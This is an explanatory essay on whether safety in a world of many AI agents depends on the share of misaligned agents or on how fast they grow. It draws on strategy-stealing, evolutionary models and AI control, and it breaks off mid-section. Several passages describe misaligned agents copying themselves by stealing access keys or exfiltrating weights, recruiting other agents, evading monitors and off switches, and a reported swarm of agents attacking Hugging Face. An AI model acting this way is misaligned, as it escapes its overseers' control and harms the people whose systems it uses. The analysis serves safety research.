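# Does safety in a world of many AIs depend on how common misaligned AIs are or on how fast they grow?

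## What the question asks

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task on its own by planning, using tools such as a web browser, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose a million agents work for many different owners, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A government with limited money and time could try to reduce the 1% to 0.1%, for example by paying for better training and testing. Or it could accept the 10,000 and try to slow their growth by guarding the computers they might copy themselves to and shutting down the ones it catches. The question is which approach would do more for safety.

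That depends on facts the example leaves open. If the 10,000 never multiply, cutting them to 1,000 permanently removes nine tenths of the problem. If they double every month while the number of other agents stays the same, they will be back to 10,000 in a little over three months. And if a single misaligned agent could cause a catastrophe, the remaining 1,000 are still more than enough to cause one, and slower growth does not help much either.

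### A world without a single ruler

The question only arises in a multipolar world, where many AIs hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to put down any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The number of agents does not determine which kind of world it is, because a singleton can contain a great variety of agents with separate goals, as a democratic state does. Four rival AIs of about equal strength could make a world multipolar, but a million agents under one unchallengeable authority would still be a singleton.

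If a singleton is itself an AI, safety depends almost entirely on whether that AI is aligned, because no rival remains to correct it if it is not. The growth of a bad minority matters less under a singleton, which could deliberately change which kinds of agent thrive beneath it, than in a multipolar world, where nobody has that power. Bostrom counts this ability to steer away from harmful evolutionary paths among a singleton's advantages.

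According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), most current safety methods were developed with a single powerful AI in mind. But the economics of software suggest that there will be many. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the enormous cost of training one over millions of running copies. They also warn that aligning each agent with its own user would not prevent conflict, because the users may want incompatible things. That problem is real but separate from the question here, since the 990,000 aligned agents in the example could come into conflict with each other even if the other 10,000 did not exist.

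The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to compare the safety of a world with many AIs to that of a world ruled by one. They suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a one in ten chance of being aligned. If a single AI rules, there is a 90% risk that humanity has no powerful advocate. If there are many AIs, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in that case. They make an exception for a world in which the AIs fight one another persistently, since people could die in the crossfire. Their judgement seems reasonable, but it considers only the share of AIs that are aligned when they come into existence, and leaves open whether a tenth will still be aligned some years later.

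Two arguments about multipolar worlds support opposite answers to that further question. The reassuring one is that a misaligned AI in such a world need not be a disaster. Most human societies stay orderly despite having a fair number of criminals and people without conscience, because the others outnumber them and act together against them. Aligned AIs could contain a rogue in the same way if there are enough of them and attack is not much easier than defence. Developers would also get more than one attempt at alignment, since later, better systems could overtake an early one that turned out badly.

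The argument for worry starts with competition. An AI that spends part of its effort on helping people has less left for expansion than an AI that spends everything on expansion. Given enough time, the AI that only expands could control most of the resources, even if it started small. Competition could also make aligned AIs less aligned, if their owners or successors drop whatever slows them down. Even without competition, AIs that keep learning from one another may drift, and most directions they could drift in lead away from human goals.

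The two arguments are compatible. The case for reassurance depends on how many AIs in a population are aligned at a given moment, while the case for worry is about the trend. A population can be safe today because most of its AIs are aligned and still be on its way to losing that majority.

Writers on AI often use "rogue" loosely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), for instance, applies it to AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals humans did not intend. It helps to separate these conditions, because a misaligned AI may still run on its owner's servers, where the owner can switch it off on discovering the problem. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that runs outside any human's control. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar term, "rogue deployment",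 for a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. In the example, all 10,000 agents are misaligned, but possibly none of them is rogue.

### Three measures of how common misaligned AIs are

The share of agents that are misaligned and the number of misaligned agents can move in opposite directions. The market research firm IDC (2025) projects more than a billion actively deployed agents by 2029, forty times as many as in 2025. If 0.1% of a billion agents were misaligned, there would be a million of them. Developers would have cut the share to a tenth of the 1% in the example, while the number of misaligned agents would have grown to a hundred times the example's 10,000.

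The share of AI agents that are misaligned can fall while their number grows. Whether that counts as progress depends on what the misaligned agents can do. If aligned agents have to outbid or monitor them, the share matters, because the number of aligned agents has grown too. If some fixed number of agents is enough for a harmful project, such as breaking into a power grid, the number of misaligned agents matters, and the extra aligned agents help only to the extent that they guard that grid.

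The size of an AI population also depends on what counts as a member. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count an AI system only when it is active and can help to add further members. A stolen copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) does not count while it sits idle on a disk. A controlling agent and its subordinate agents count as one member if they act as one system. Under that rule, the 10,000 might become a few hundred without any change in the world. A figure of around 10,000 is plausible, since Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has already run about that many agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids.

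Prevalence can also mean the share of resources that misaligned agents hold, especially compute, the processing power agents run on. Suppose each of the 10,000 misaligned agents has fifty times the compute of an ordinary agent. They are still 1% of the agents, but they now have about a third of the compute. A random sample of agents would therefore make the problem look much smaller than a random sample of processors would.

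An incident from 2026 illustrates how a small share of AIs can still be a large enough number to do harm. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard test of hacking skill. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them came together on a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those 700 were a few per cent of the agents at most, but they were enough to break into the company's systems.

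### Growth and removal

A group of misaligned agents can grow by copying itself. Crawley and Tanaka describe several ways this could happen. Agents could steal customers' access keys to paid AI services and run more agents at the customers' expense. They could break into other people's machines and install a freely available model there. They could also smuggle their own weights to an outside server and run them there.

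A misaligned population can also grow by gaining resources. The number of agents may stay at 10,000 while they earn, buy or seize more compute, so anyone who tracks only that number will miss the growth.

The group can also grow by recruiting existing agents, which is how the swarm in the Hugging Face incident gained members. Recruitment needs no new hardware, and guarding computers against unauthorised copies does not stop it. Each recruit also shifts the balance more than a new copy does, because the misaligned side gains an agent and the aligned side loses one. This difference is slight when 1% of agents are misaligned, but considerable when the share is closer to half. Recruitment ends when there are no agents left to recruit, whereas copying can continue as long as there is compute.

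A group of misaligned agents can lose members as well as gain them. People, or AIs working for them, can shut agents down, correct them or cut them off from what they need, and some agents stop on their own when their compute budget runs out. If the 10,000 agents gain 2,000 in a month and lose 3,000, they shrink to 9,000. If they lose only 1,000, they grow to 11,000, and the next month starts from that new total. A slow-copying group can therefore take over while a fast-copying one shrinks, so "growth rate" here means growth after subtracting losses.

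Misaligned AIs can also be hard to remove. Axios reports that there is no single off switch for AI because, although companies can turn off individual servers, the strongest systems run across many. Companies are therefore experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut off the resources they use. Researchers do not yet know whether these defences would work on a system built to evade them.

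Even effective removal may not reduce the number of misaligned agents. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) considers a growing population of authorised agents that occasionally produces an unauthorised copy. Monitors catch these copies fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every line of descent eventually dies out. The total number of unauthorised copies can still rise without limit if the authorised population starts new lines faster than the old ones disappear. In the million-agent example, if one in a thousand of the 990,000 aligned agents went wrong each month, that would add 990 misaligned agents in the first month, whatever happened to the original 10,000. The government's two options therefore overlap, because better training lowers the share of misaligned agents and also slows this inflow.

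### Three bodies of theory

Biologists use invasion analysis to work out whether a new type, while still rare, will increase or die out in a population of another type. The outcome depends on how fast the new type grows compared with the resident type, and its starting number mostly affects how long the process takes. Cadotte applies the idea to AI agents. A variant that copies itself faster than the others can become common enough to push the population's average past a safety limit, even though no individual agent has changed its behaviour. An evaluator who tested each agent once, at the start, would not foresee this.

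Epidemic theory applies when one agent's misbehaviour spreads to others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, divides the process into a rare first lapse, its spread to agents that encounter it in messages or shared files, and recovery, when an affected agent corrects itself. An agent that would hardly ever invent a forbidden shortcut may still follow one it finds in work already under way. The behaviour keeps spreading if each affected agent affects, on average, more than one other before it recovers or is isolated. The risk to the whole population can therefore be large even if first lapses are very rare. Wu and colleagues propose this as an explanation and have tested some parts of it separately, but they have not observed an outbreak that ran its whole course unaided.

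The third body of theory comes from security studies and concerns the balance of offence and defence, or how much effort it takes to stop an attack of a given size. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online essay, gives the usual reason for thinking that attackers have the advantage, which is that a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs to succeed only once. It adds that defensive AIs must obey the law and a hostile AI need not. But defenders can also have the advantage, because an intruder has to stay hidden at every step and larger operations are more likely to be noticed. Depending on which of these effects is stronger, 990,000 aligned agents might be ample protection against 10,000 misaligned ones or poor protection against a single one.

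### Five answers

There are five answers to the question of what safety depends on.

1. The share decides. Enough aligned AIs can contain the others, so the government in the example should aim for 0.1%.
2. Growth decides. A lasting growth advantage, however small, will in time overturn any starting share.
3. A critical mass decides. Below a certain size a misaligned group dwindles and above it the group takes off, so everything depends on which side of the line 10,000 falls.
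4. Contagion decides. The 10,000 matter less than how readily the other 990,000 would follow their example.
5. One attacker is enough. Neither 0.1% nor slower growth will do, and safety requires either no misaligned agents at all or far stronger defences.

Which of these two answers is right depends largely on three questions of fact. One is whether aligned AIs can grow as fast as misaligned ones. If they can, a majority of 99% could stay at 99%, and the second answer becomes much weaker. Another is whether the misaligned share is fixed. Many of the million agents would probably be copies of a few models, so one shared flaw or persuasive message might turn 1% into 40% in a day, making a careful measurement of the 1% of little use. The third is whether people and other AIs could remove escaped AIs faster than they multiply. If so, the 10,000 would be a nuisance that needs constant policing,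 but otherwise cutting them to 1,000 would only postpone the trouble.

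## The view that the share of misaligned AIs decides

Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people could then hope to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are eventually used. They could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI, and every group could seek influence by the AI's own methods. The misaligned AI would have no advantage over the other 99 competitors, so it should expect to end up with about 1% of the total, the share it started with.

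The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win it similar influence. "Stealing" here means copying. If the assumption is true and all agents have equal resources, the world of a million agents in the earlier example is fairly safe as it stands. The 990,000 aligned agents amount to 99 groups of 10,000, so the 10,000 misaligned agents can expect to hold only about 1% of the influence.

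### Taylor's theorem

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which proves it for an abstract contest. Each of n players picks an action, and a rule then divides a prize of size 1 among them. The division may also depend on a fact about the world, X, that the players do not know. Taylor calls this a unit-sum game. It is symmetric if the division depends on the players' actions but not on their identities, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

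Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, and knows the other players' policy (the probabilities with which they choose their actions). Then it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever X is. For k = 100, 99% of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99%.

In the proof, the coalition forms k − 1 groups, each the same size as the opposing side, perhaps with some players left over. Each group draws its actions at random with the same probabilities as the opponents. Counting the opponents, there are then k groups of equal size with identical policies, so in a symmetric game their expected shares are equal. Because all the shares add up to 1, each group's expected share is at most 1/k, which leaves the coalition with at least 1 − 1/k.

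A small example shows how aligned AIs can keep their share by copying a misaligned AI's strategy. Four AIs, three of them aligned, are looking for a mineral deposit that lies at either an eastern or a western site. Each can dig at one site. Those who dig at the right one divide the deposit equally, and if nobody does, all four share it. The misaligned AI digs in the east with a probability of 80%. If the three aligned AIs all dig in the west and the deposit is in the east, the misaligned AI has an 80% chance of taking everything and a 20% chance of taking a quarter, so it expects 85% of the deposit. But if each aligned AI also chooses at random, independently and with an 80% chance of east, each of the four expects a quarter wherever the deposit lies. The aligned AIs together then expect 75%, without having to know which site is right.

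The guarantee and Christiano's 99% both concern expected values. If the contest is winner-take-all, an expected share of 99% means a 1% chance of getting nothing. That is much worse than certainly losing 1% of the universe, at least for anyone who cares about human survival. That risk would still be a strong reason to aim for a smaller misaligned share, since cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% would cut the chance of total loss tenfold.

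A comment below Taylor's post points out that the theorem's guarantee cannot be strengthened. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour divide the prize, or all five share it if they all choose the same colour. Two of the players are misaligned AIs, and they choose one red and one blue. If the three aligned AIs all choose the same colour, the misaligned AI that chose the other colour takes the whole prize. Their best choice is to split two and one, which puts one aligned and one misaligned AI in the smaller group, each with half the prize. The three aligned AIs, 60% of the players, therefore win 50% of the prize, which is exactly what the theorem guarantees them, because the largest k that fits a 60% coalition is 2.

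This loss is negligible for a large majority, since 98.5% of the players can secure about 98.48%, but it matters more when the sides are closer in size. Because the players in the theorem are interchangeable, a player is best read as a unit of compute or money rather than an agent. In the earlier variation where each of the 10,000 misaligned agents has fifty times the compute of an ordinary one, the aligned side has 99% of the agents but only 66.4% of the compute. That is just short of two thirds, so the theorem guarantees the aligned side no more than half.

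Taylor also proved that a majority can sometimes do far better than its share. Suppose a hundred players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number divide the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a number chosen at random, they can expect to win almost the whole prize, because each outsider has only one chance in a thousand of naming it too. The other 49 can do nothing to prevent this, so no general strategy can guarantee a minority more than a negligible share, even if it is close to half. But the 51 have to keep their number secret, and Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The copying strategy avoids that weakness because each of its groups only has to coordinate internally, as the minority does.

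It is less clear how far this applies to real competition. Real competitors start from different positions, and the best way to gain resources depends on the starting position. If a misaligned AI grows by abusing its access to one company's servers, a group without that access cannot literally copy the method. Taylor suggests treating an "action" as a rule for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But it is not obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour, and Taylor leaves that problem open.

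### Flexible influence

People also do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned AI with a fixed goal can start working towards it at once. Copying its plan would not help people if the plan led only to that goal. Christiano therefore limits the assumption to "flexible" influence, such as money, which its holders can decide how to use later. An aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Christiano thinks most ways of gathering resources can be copied in this way, but a clever manoeuvre in a parliament with obscure rules may not be, if the rules favour one set of values over another.

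Christiano argues that shares of influence matter so much because the long-run outcome depends roughly on what is physically achievable and how much weight different preferences carry. Present decisions hardly affect what is achievable. Settling space faster would bring in more resources, but only a few decades' worth, and the relevant astronomical events take billions of years. So unless people go extinct, what they decide now mostly changes the relative weights. He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually, since otherwise there would be some change that all of them preferred, though he grants that bargaining can fail.

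Christiano concludes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the other way around. Some strategies involve giving influence to others, for instance by trading only with agents that share one's goals. If 1% of potential partners are misaligned, a misaligned AI that follows this rule can trade with only that 1%, while an aligned AI that copies it can trade with the other 99%. A rule that works for the minority should therefore work at least as well for the majority, but a minority that copied it from the majority would cut itself off from nearly the whole economy.

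Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, the most important being that people may be unable to build AIs that are both capable and aligned. He also thinks a large coalition of people has a better option than copying the minority, which is to stop it from doing harm.

This is a different argument, and I would say a stronger one.

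An aligned majority that copies the misaligned minority's strategies can at best keep the proportions at 99 to 1, whereas stopping the minority can shrink its share. Stopping also works against strategies that the majority could not or would not copy, such as robbing banks. But the case for stopping can't rely on both groups having the same strategies available. Whether the majority can stop the minority depends on how much stronger the majority is and how hard the minority is to stop.

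### Relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, uses Kim Jong Un as an example of a misaligned agent. North Korea has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably biological and chemical weapons. Two hundred years ago, a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today, North Korea is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak infers that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not its absolute power.

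Barak measures intelligence in units of compute, which can go to attack, defence or neutral, profit-driven work. He argues that order holds today because societies spend more on policing, defence, safety and welfare than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on harm. AI will make each unit of effort more effective for both sides, so that order should survive as long as defenders have more intelligence than attackers.

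The neutral category makes a large difference, because an aligned majority that is busy with other things gives little protection. Suppose misaligned AIs hold 1% of all compute and use all of it for attack. If aligned AIs hold the other 99% and devote 5% of it to defence, defence outweighs attack by about five to one. If they devote only 1% of it, the two are about equal. The attacking category also differs somewhat from the misaligned share, because people can direct obedient AIs to do harm, and some misaligned AIs may never attack anyone.

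Barak accepts that AI might help attackers more than defenders, which would change the ratio that counts as safe. He gives several reasons to think the change would be limited. The effort an attack takes may grow faster than the damage it does, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. If effort rose with the square of the damage, for example, an attacker with a hundred times the resources could do only ten times the damage. Lack of intelligence may also have hampered defenders more than attackers in the past. Barak also suggests that attackers who calculated better would not have carried out Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001, because such attacks more often than not failed to advance the attackers' aims.

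He also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that civilisation will by default be devastated once technology reaches a certain level. If aligned superintelligent AIs dominate, Barak expects them to discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. Governments could help, as they showed in the COVID-19 pandemic by imposing restrictions that few people had thought possible. This reply is the least secure step in his argument, because it requires the aligned side to discover every dangerous technology first, and early discovery helps only if a defence exists and someone can build it in time.

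In the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, Barak said that the aligned side must dominate completely, with an advantage like the one the United States has over North Korea, not like its nuclear balance with Russia. In this form of the share view, some ratio of aligned to misaligned AIs is safe, but a 51% majority may not be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether even a very large advantage would be enough against some biological weapons.

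A majority also helps only against opponents it can find. Barak puts more weight on detection than on prevention, and quotes a former colleague's remark that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. One failure is enough to defeat a model's refusals, whereas an intruder must stay hidden at every step. If monitors had an independent 5% chance of catching each step, a fifty-step plan would have about an 8% chance of going unnoticed. A majority of compute provides protection partly by letting defenders run more monitors.

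Barak's essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) adds that a player with much greater intelligence than its opponent can predict the opponent's strategy, though not its random choices, and can find moves that the opponent does not know exist. If intelligence scales with compute, and good actors hold most of the compute and use it wisely, many contests that now favour the attacker could come to favour the defender. Greater intelligence would also help the majority meet Taylor's condition that it knows the minority's policy, since her theorem requires it to know only the probabilities of the minority's random choices, not their outcomes. A minority that has kept its existence secret would still be a problem, because the majority cannot predict the strategy of an opponent it has not noticed.

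### How aligned AIs could come to outnumber the others

Christiano and Barak both start from a world in which most power is already in aligned hands. Holden Karnofsky describes how such a world might come about without heroic efforts or brilliant new ideas. He considers AIs of roughly human ability and thinks that aligning them could be anything from trivial to extremely hard. If it takes little money or effort, most developers will do it, and aligned AIs will greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

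Aligning AIs could be easy for several reasons. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", so a little further training might be enough to make the model act on it. An AI of only human ability may find it too difficult to deceive supervisors who carry out basic checks. Developers could also train watchdog AIs to make the best case that other AIs are dangerous, and have people examine a random sample of those cases in depth. Karnofsky expected conditions to get worse as developers trained models more on the results of long tasks, because such training has more room to reward deception. Developers have since moved toward this kind of training.

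The aligned majority could then carry out alignment research, monitor other AIs and find security holes before attackers do. These AIs might discover a cheap method of alignment that everyone adopts, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments enforce strict standards. Karnofsky thinks the majority's advantage could grow as people and aligned AIs use their greater numbers to press for measures that suppress misaligned systems. The misaligned share would then fall over time, which is a stronger conclusion than Christiano's.

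Karnofsky concedes that a heavily outnumbered group of misaligned AIs might still cause a catastrophe. He does not think we should expect this by default, because capable people who wanted to cause mass destruction have appeared from time to time and have not managed it alone. Misaligned AIs might also hold back if they were likely to lose. The historical evidence has limited value because none of those people could copy themselves. The deterrence argument is better, but it applies only to AIs that want something they could lose by failing.

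Karnofsky holds that each improvement in research, monitoring or security raises the odds of a good outcome, so the result does not depend on luck alone. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, and in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says the field of AI safety has moved from theorising to concrete projects with clear goals.

### Keeping most compute in aligned hands

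A government that accepts the share view should watch compute. Barak calls control of compute crucial and hopes that institutions at least somewhat accountable to the public will control most of it, as they do money and weapons today.

The government could improve the ratio of defence to attack by reducing the misaligned share or by devoting more compute to defence. In the example above, cutting the misaligned share from 1% to 0.1% would raise the ratio from about five to one to about fifty to one. To get the same result through defence alone, the aligned side would have to devote half its compute to it. This is a strong argument for better alignment if a tenfold cut is achievable with reasonable effort. Barak wants both, and proposes that a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute should always go to safety research, monitoring and reducing harm, so that defence grows with total compute.

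Keeping compute in aligned hands does not require limiting it to a small group. In his 2026 essay, Barak warns against restricting advanced AI in this way because the group could use it to seize power. In cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into spreading good defensive tools, particularly to hospitals and other institutions that cannot afford security staff, as into blocking attackers. Under such a policy, some compute will reach bad actors, and safety depends on a much larger amount reaching everyone else.

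All these recommendations depend on the proportions lasting. If aligned and misaligned AIs both double their resources every year, a ratio of 99 to 1 stays 99 to 1, and a government that has achieved a safe ratio can keep it. In Christiano's argument, equal growth follows from the strategy-stealing assumption, because groups that use the same methods should get the same returns. Barak's argument compares the two sides at a given moment, so the comparison has to hold again each year.

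Equal growth is not quite enough either, because aligned AIs can have misaligned successors. Suppose that 1% of the successors of aligned AIs are misaligned in each generation, while misaligned AIs have only misaligned successors. Both groups multiply equally fast, but an aligned share of 99% falls below half after 68 generations. If people also correct a fifth of the misaligned AIs in each generation, the misaligned share levels off at just under 5%.

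*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, models this process in more detail. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems into cooperative work, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative work, which undermines it. In the central version of the model, which cites Christiano, both kinds are equally able to reproduce themselves. Uncooperative work starts at 5% of the labour but settles at around 25%, because cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident and the reverse does not happen. Halving the rate of such accidents would keep the share just under 10%, and so would making detection and repair three to six times as effective. EleutherAI had only weak evidence for several of the rates, and the model treats all present misbehaviour as if it could propagate itself, which is not yet true. The 25% figure is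 therefore a weak forecast, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

In the 2026 essay, Barak imagines AI systems that continuously help to build their successors. He thinks their misalignment will either grow or shrink, and he is optimistic that with enough investment developers can make it shrink as the systems become more capable.

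## The view that growth rates decide

On the growth view, no ratio of aligned to misaligned AIs stays safe if the misaligned ones grow faster. This reasoning comes from biologists' work on invasion.

### Invasion

In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle disputes by display instead of fighting to the death. A common answer was that restraint is good for the species. They instead considered what would happen if a rare individual that fought without restraint appeared among restrained ones.

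A simplified version of their model, now a textbook example, has two types of animal, hawks and doves, competing for pieces of food worth 10 units each. Two doves share the food, so each gets 5 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 10. When hawks are rare, whether one animal in a hundred or one in a million, a hawk meets almost only doves, so it gets about twice as much food as a dove and leaves more offspring.

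In general, a rare type invades if it grows faster than the resident type while nearly all its neighbours are residents. This condition does not depend on its starting share. Chance can still wipe out a single hawk before it breeds, but the 10,000 misaligned agents in the earlier example are too numerous for chance to matter much.

The rule does not say how far an invasion will go. Suppose that when two hawks fight, the winner gets the food and the loser suffers an injury that costs 30 units. Each hawk then loses 10 units on average from such a meeting, and hawks stop spreading at a third of the population, where they do no better than doves. The calculation below leaves out effects of this kind and keeps the growth advantage constant. (An advantage that depends on the size of the group is the starting point of the critical-mass view.)

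### How share and growth combine

Let M be the number of misaligned AIs and A the number of aligned ones, or the compute each side holds. Suppose M and A grow at constant net rates m and a per month. After t months, M has been multiplied by e^(mt) and A by e^(at), so the ratio M/A has been multiplied by e^(st), where s = m − a is the growth advantage of the misaligned AIs.

If x is the misaligned share, then M/A equals x/(1 − x). Taking logarithms gives the share-growth equation, in which x₀ is the starting share:

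ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) + st

The left-hand side rises by s every month and reaches zero when the two groups are equal, so misaligned AIs make up half the population after ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) / s months.

Suppose misaligned AIs grow at a rate of 0.15 a month and aligned ones at 0.05, so that s is 0.1. A misaligned share of 1% then reaches 50% in about 46 months. The table gives the time for other cases.

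| Starting misaligned share | s = 0.1 a month | s = 0.05 a month | s = 0.01 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 months | 92 months | 460 months |
| 0.1% | 69 months | 138 months | 691 months |
| 0.01% | 92 months | 184 months | 921 months |

Cutting the share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, extends the wait from 46 months to 92, and so does halving the growth advantage. The government in the earlier example could gain 23 months either by cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% or by reducing the growth advantage by a third. This is because the wait depends on the logarithm of the share but is inversely proportional to the growth advantage.

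With s at 0.1, the misaligned share grows slowly at first, from 1% to about 3% after one year and 10% after two, then reaches 27% after three years and 55% after four. After two years, aligned AIs would still hold 90%, but a government that was waiting for a worrying share before acting would have used up about half the time it had before misaligned AIs became the majority.

The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. If the aligned side needs an overwhelming lead to be safe, as Barak thinks, the danger may begin when misaligned AIs reach a 5% share, which would take about 17 months from a 1% share.

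If s is zero, as in Christiano's argument, a cut in the misaligned share from 1% to 0.1% is permanent. If s is negative, the share shrinks without further effort. With s at −0.1 a month, it falls from 1% to 0.01% in 46 months. The share doesn't reach zero if aligned AIs keep turning misaligned. If one in a thousand does so each month and s is −0.1, the share settles at 1%.

The starting share still matters in this equation. At s = 0.01, cutting it tenfold delays the halfway point by 19 years, which might be long enough for people to find a way to make s negative. A growth advantage also has to last. If misaligned AIs kept an advantage of 0.1 for one year and then lost it, their share would stop at about 3%. In practice, a government can cut the share once but has to hold growth down every month.

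### The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour AIs that put their own spread ahead of human interests. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich trace this argument to the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three, because there are many AI systems, people keep and copy some more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones.

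Selection usually produces selfish behaviour, which spreads an organism's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends it. Altruism evolves mainly towards relatives, or where the favour is likely to be returned. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between people and far more capable AIs. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies and armies to hand decisions to whichever AIs work best. An AI that breaks the law only when nobody will notice has all the options of a law-abiding AI and a few more. Each extra option that helps it spread increases s.

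Hendrycks also stresses how fast AIs could evolve. A variant with a growth advantage of 0.01 per generation takes 460 generations to go from 1% of a population to half. That is 11,500 years for a species with a generation of 25 years, but it would be 15 months for AIs that produced a new generation every day.

This gives reasons to expect a growth advantage but no way to calculate one. The economics paper *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) derives one from a game about farming. Half the AI agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and a surviving farm's chance of taking over a dead one is proportional to its investment. An altruist that sends half its beer to humans invests half as much as a selfish farm that keeps everything, so selfish farms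 acquire new farms at twice the altruists' rate while they are rare. If 5% of farms die each round, the selfish farms' growth advantage, s, starts at about 0.05 per round.

Chassang also ran the game with language models that followed short written constitutions and revised them between rounds. Altruism disappeared quickly. Altruists lasted longer when they refused to trade with selfish farms, although how well this works depends on how many others also refuse. Chassang deliberately leaves human control out of the game, so it describes a world in which people set the AIs' first principles and then don't intervene.

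*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people control the power supply and the result is still bad. Each firm owns one machine, a unit of hardware with an AI that runs it, and decides how much electricity to buy. The AI uses the first part of its output to build h copies of the machine, including its own software, and turns the rest into goods for people. In an efficient economy h is 1, so each machine replaces itself and people consume what is left. If a software error produces a machine with an h of 1.1, its descendants multiply by 1.1 each generation while the other machines only replace themselves.

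Whether the market stops the mutants depends on how well buyers can tell them from other machines. If buyers can read every machine's software perfectly, the mutants, which copy themselves too much, can have a price of zero. A firm that owns one then earns too little from the copies to justify the electricity, so it supplies less power and the mutants cannot spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the mutants get as much electricity as any other machine and can invade. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

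More surprisingly, Ely and Szentes prove that the same outcome is the only stable one when buyers can see almost everything. Suppose buyers observe how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most 0.1 either way, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. About half the time, a machine with an h of 1.1 gives a reading that no normal machine could give. If buyers destroy its copies whenever that happens, its line multiplies by only 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 per generation and dies out. But a machine with an h of 1.01 gives such a reading only 0.5% of the time, so its line multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and invades. This happens because, for small deviations, the chance of detection shrinks with the square of the deviation, while the reproductive advantage shrinks only in proportion to it.

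The share-growth equation makes this result less alarming. In the example, the mutant needs about 930 generations to go from 1% to half. If the readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing mutant would spread a hundred times more slowly, and the same change would take about 92,000 generations. Near-perfect monitoring could therefore make the instability too slow to matter, though the efficient economy would still not be strictly stable. The proof also requires errors to taper off towards the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with an h of 1.01 would be detectable 5% of the time, and buyers could eliminate it.

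### AIs that design their successors

In both of these economies, AIs spread largely unchanged. An AI that designs its own successor could produce something very different from itself in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts evolutionary theory to this case by placing all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree. Each program branches to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. The process never returns to an earlier program, whereas a DNA mutation can reverse.

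People control what Harris calls the fitness function, which is the amount of compute they give to each program's descendants. They can base it on test results, their own judgement or anything else. They can refuse to run a successor, but they do not control the branches, because the program determines which successors it proposes.

Each program produces successors in an amount equal to its own amount times its fitness, divided among the possible successors according to their probabilities. The total grows by a factor equal to the average fitness. A program's own fitness therefore determines only how much its line grows in the first generation, and later growth depends on the fitness of its descendants.

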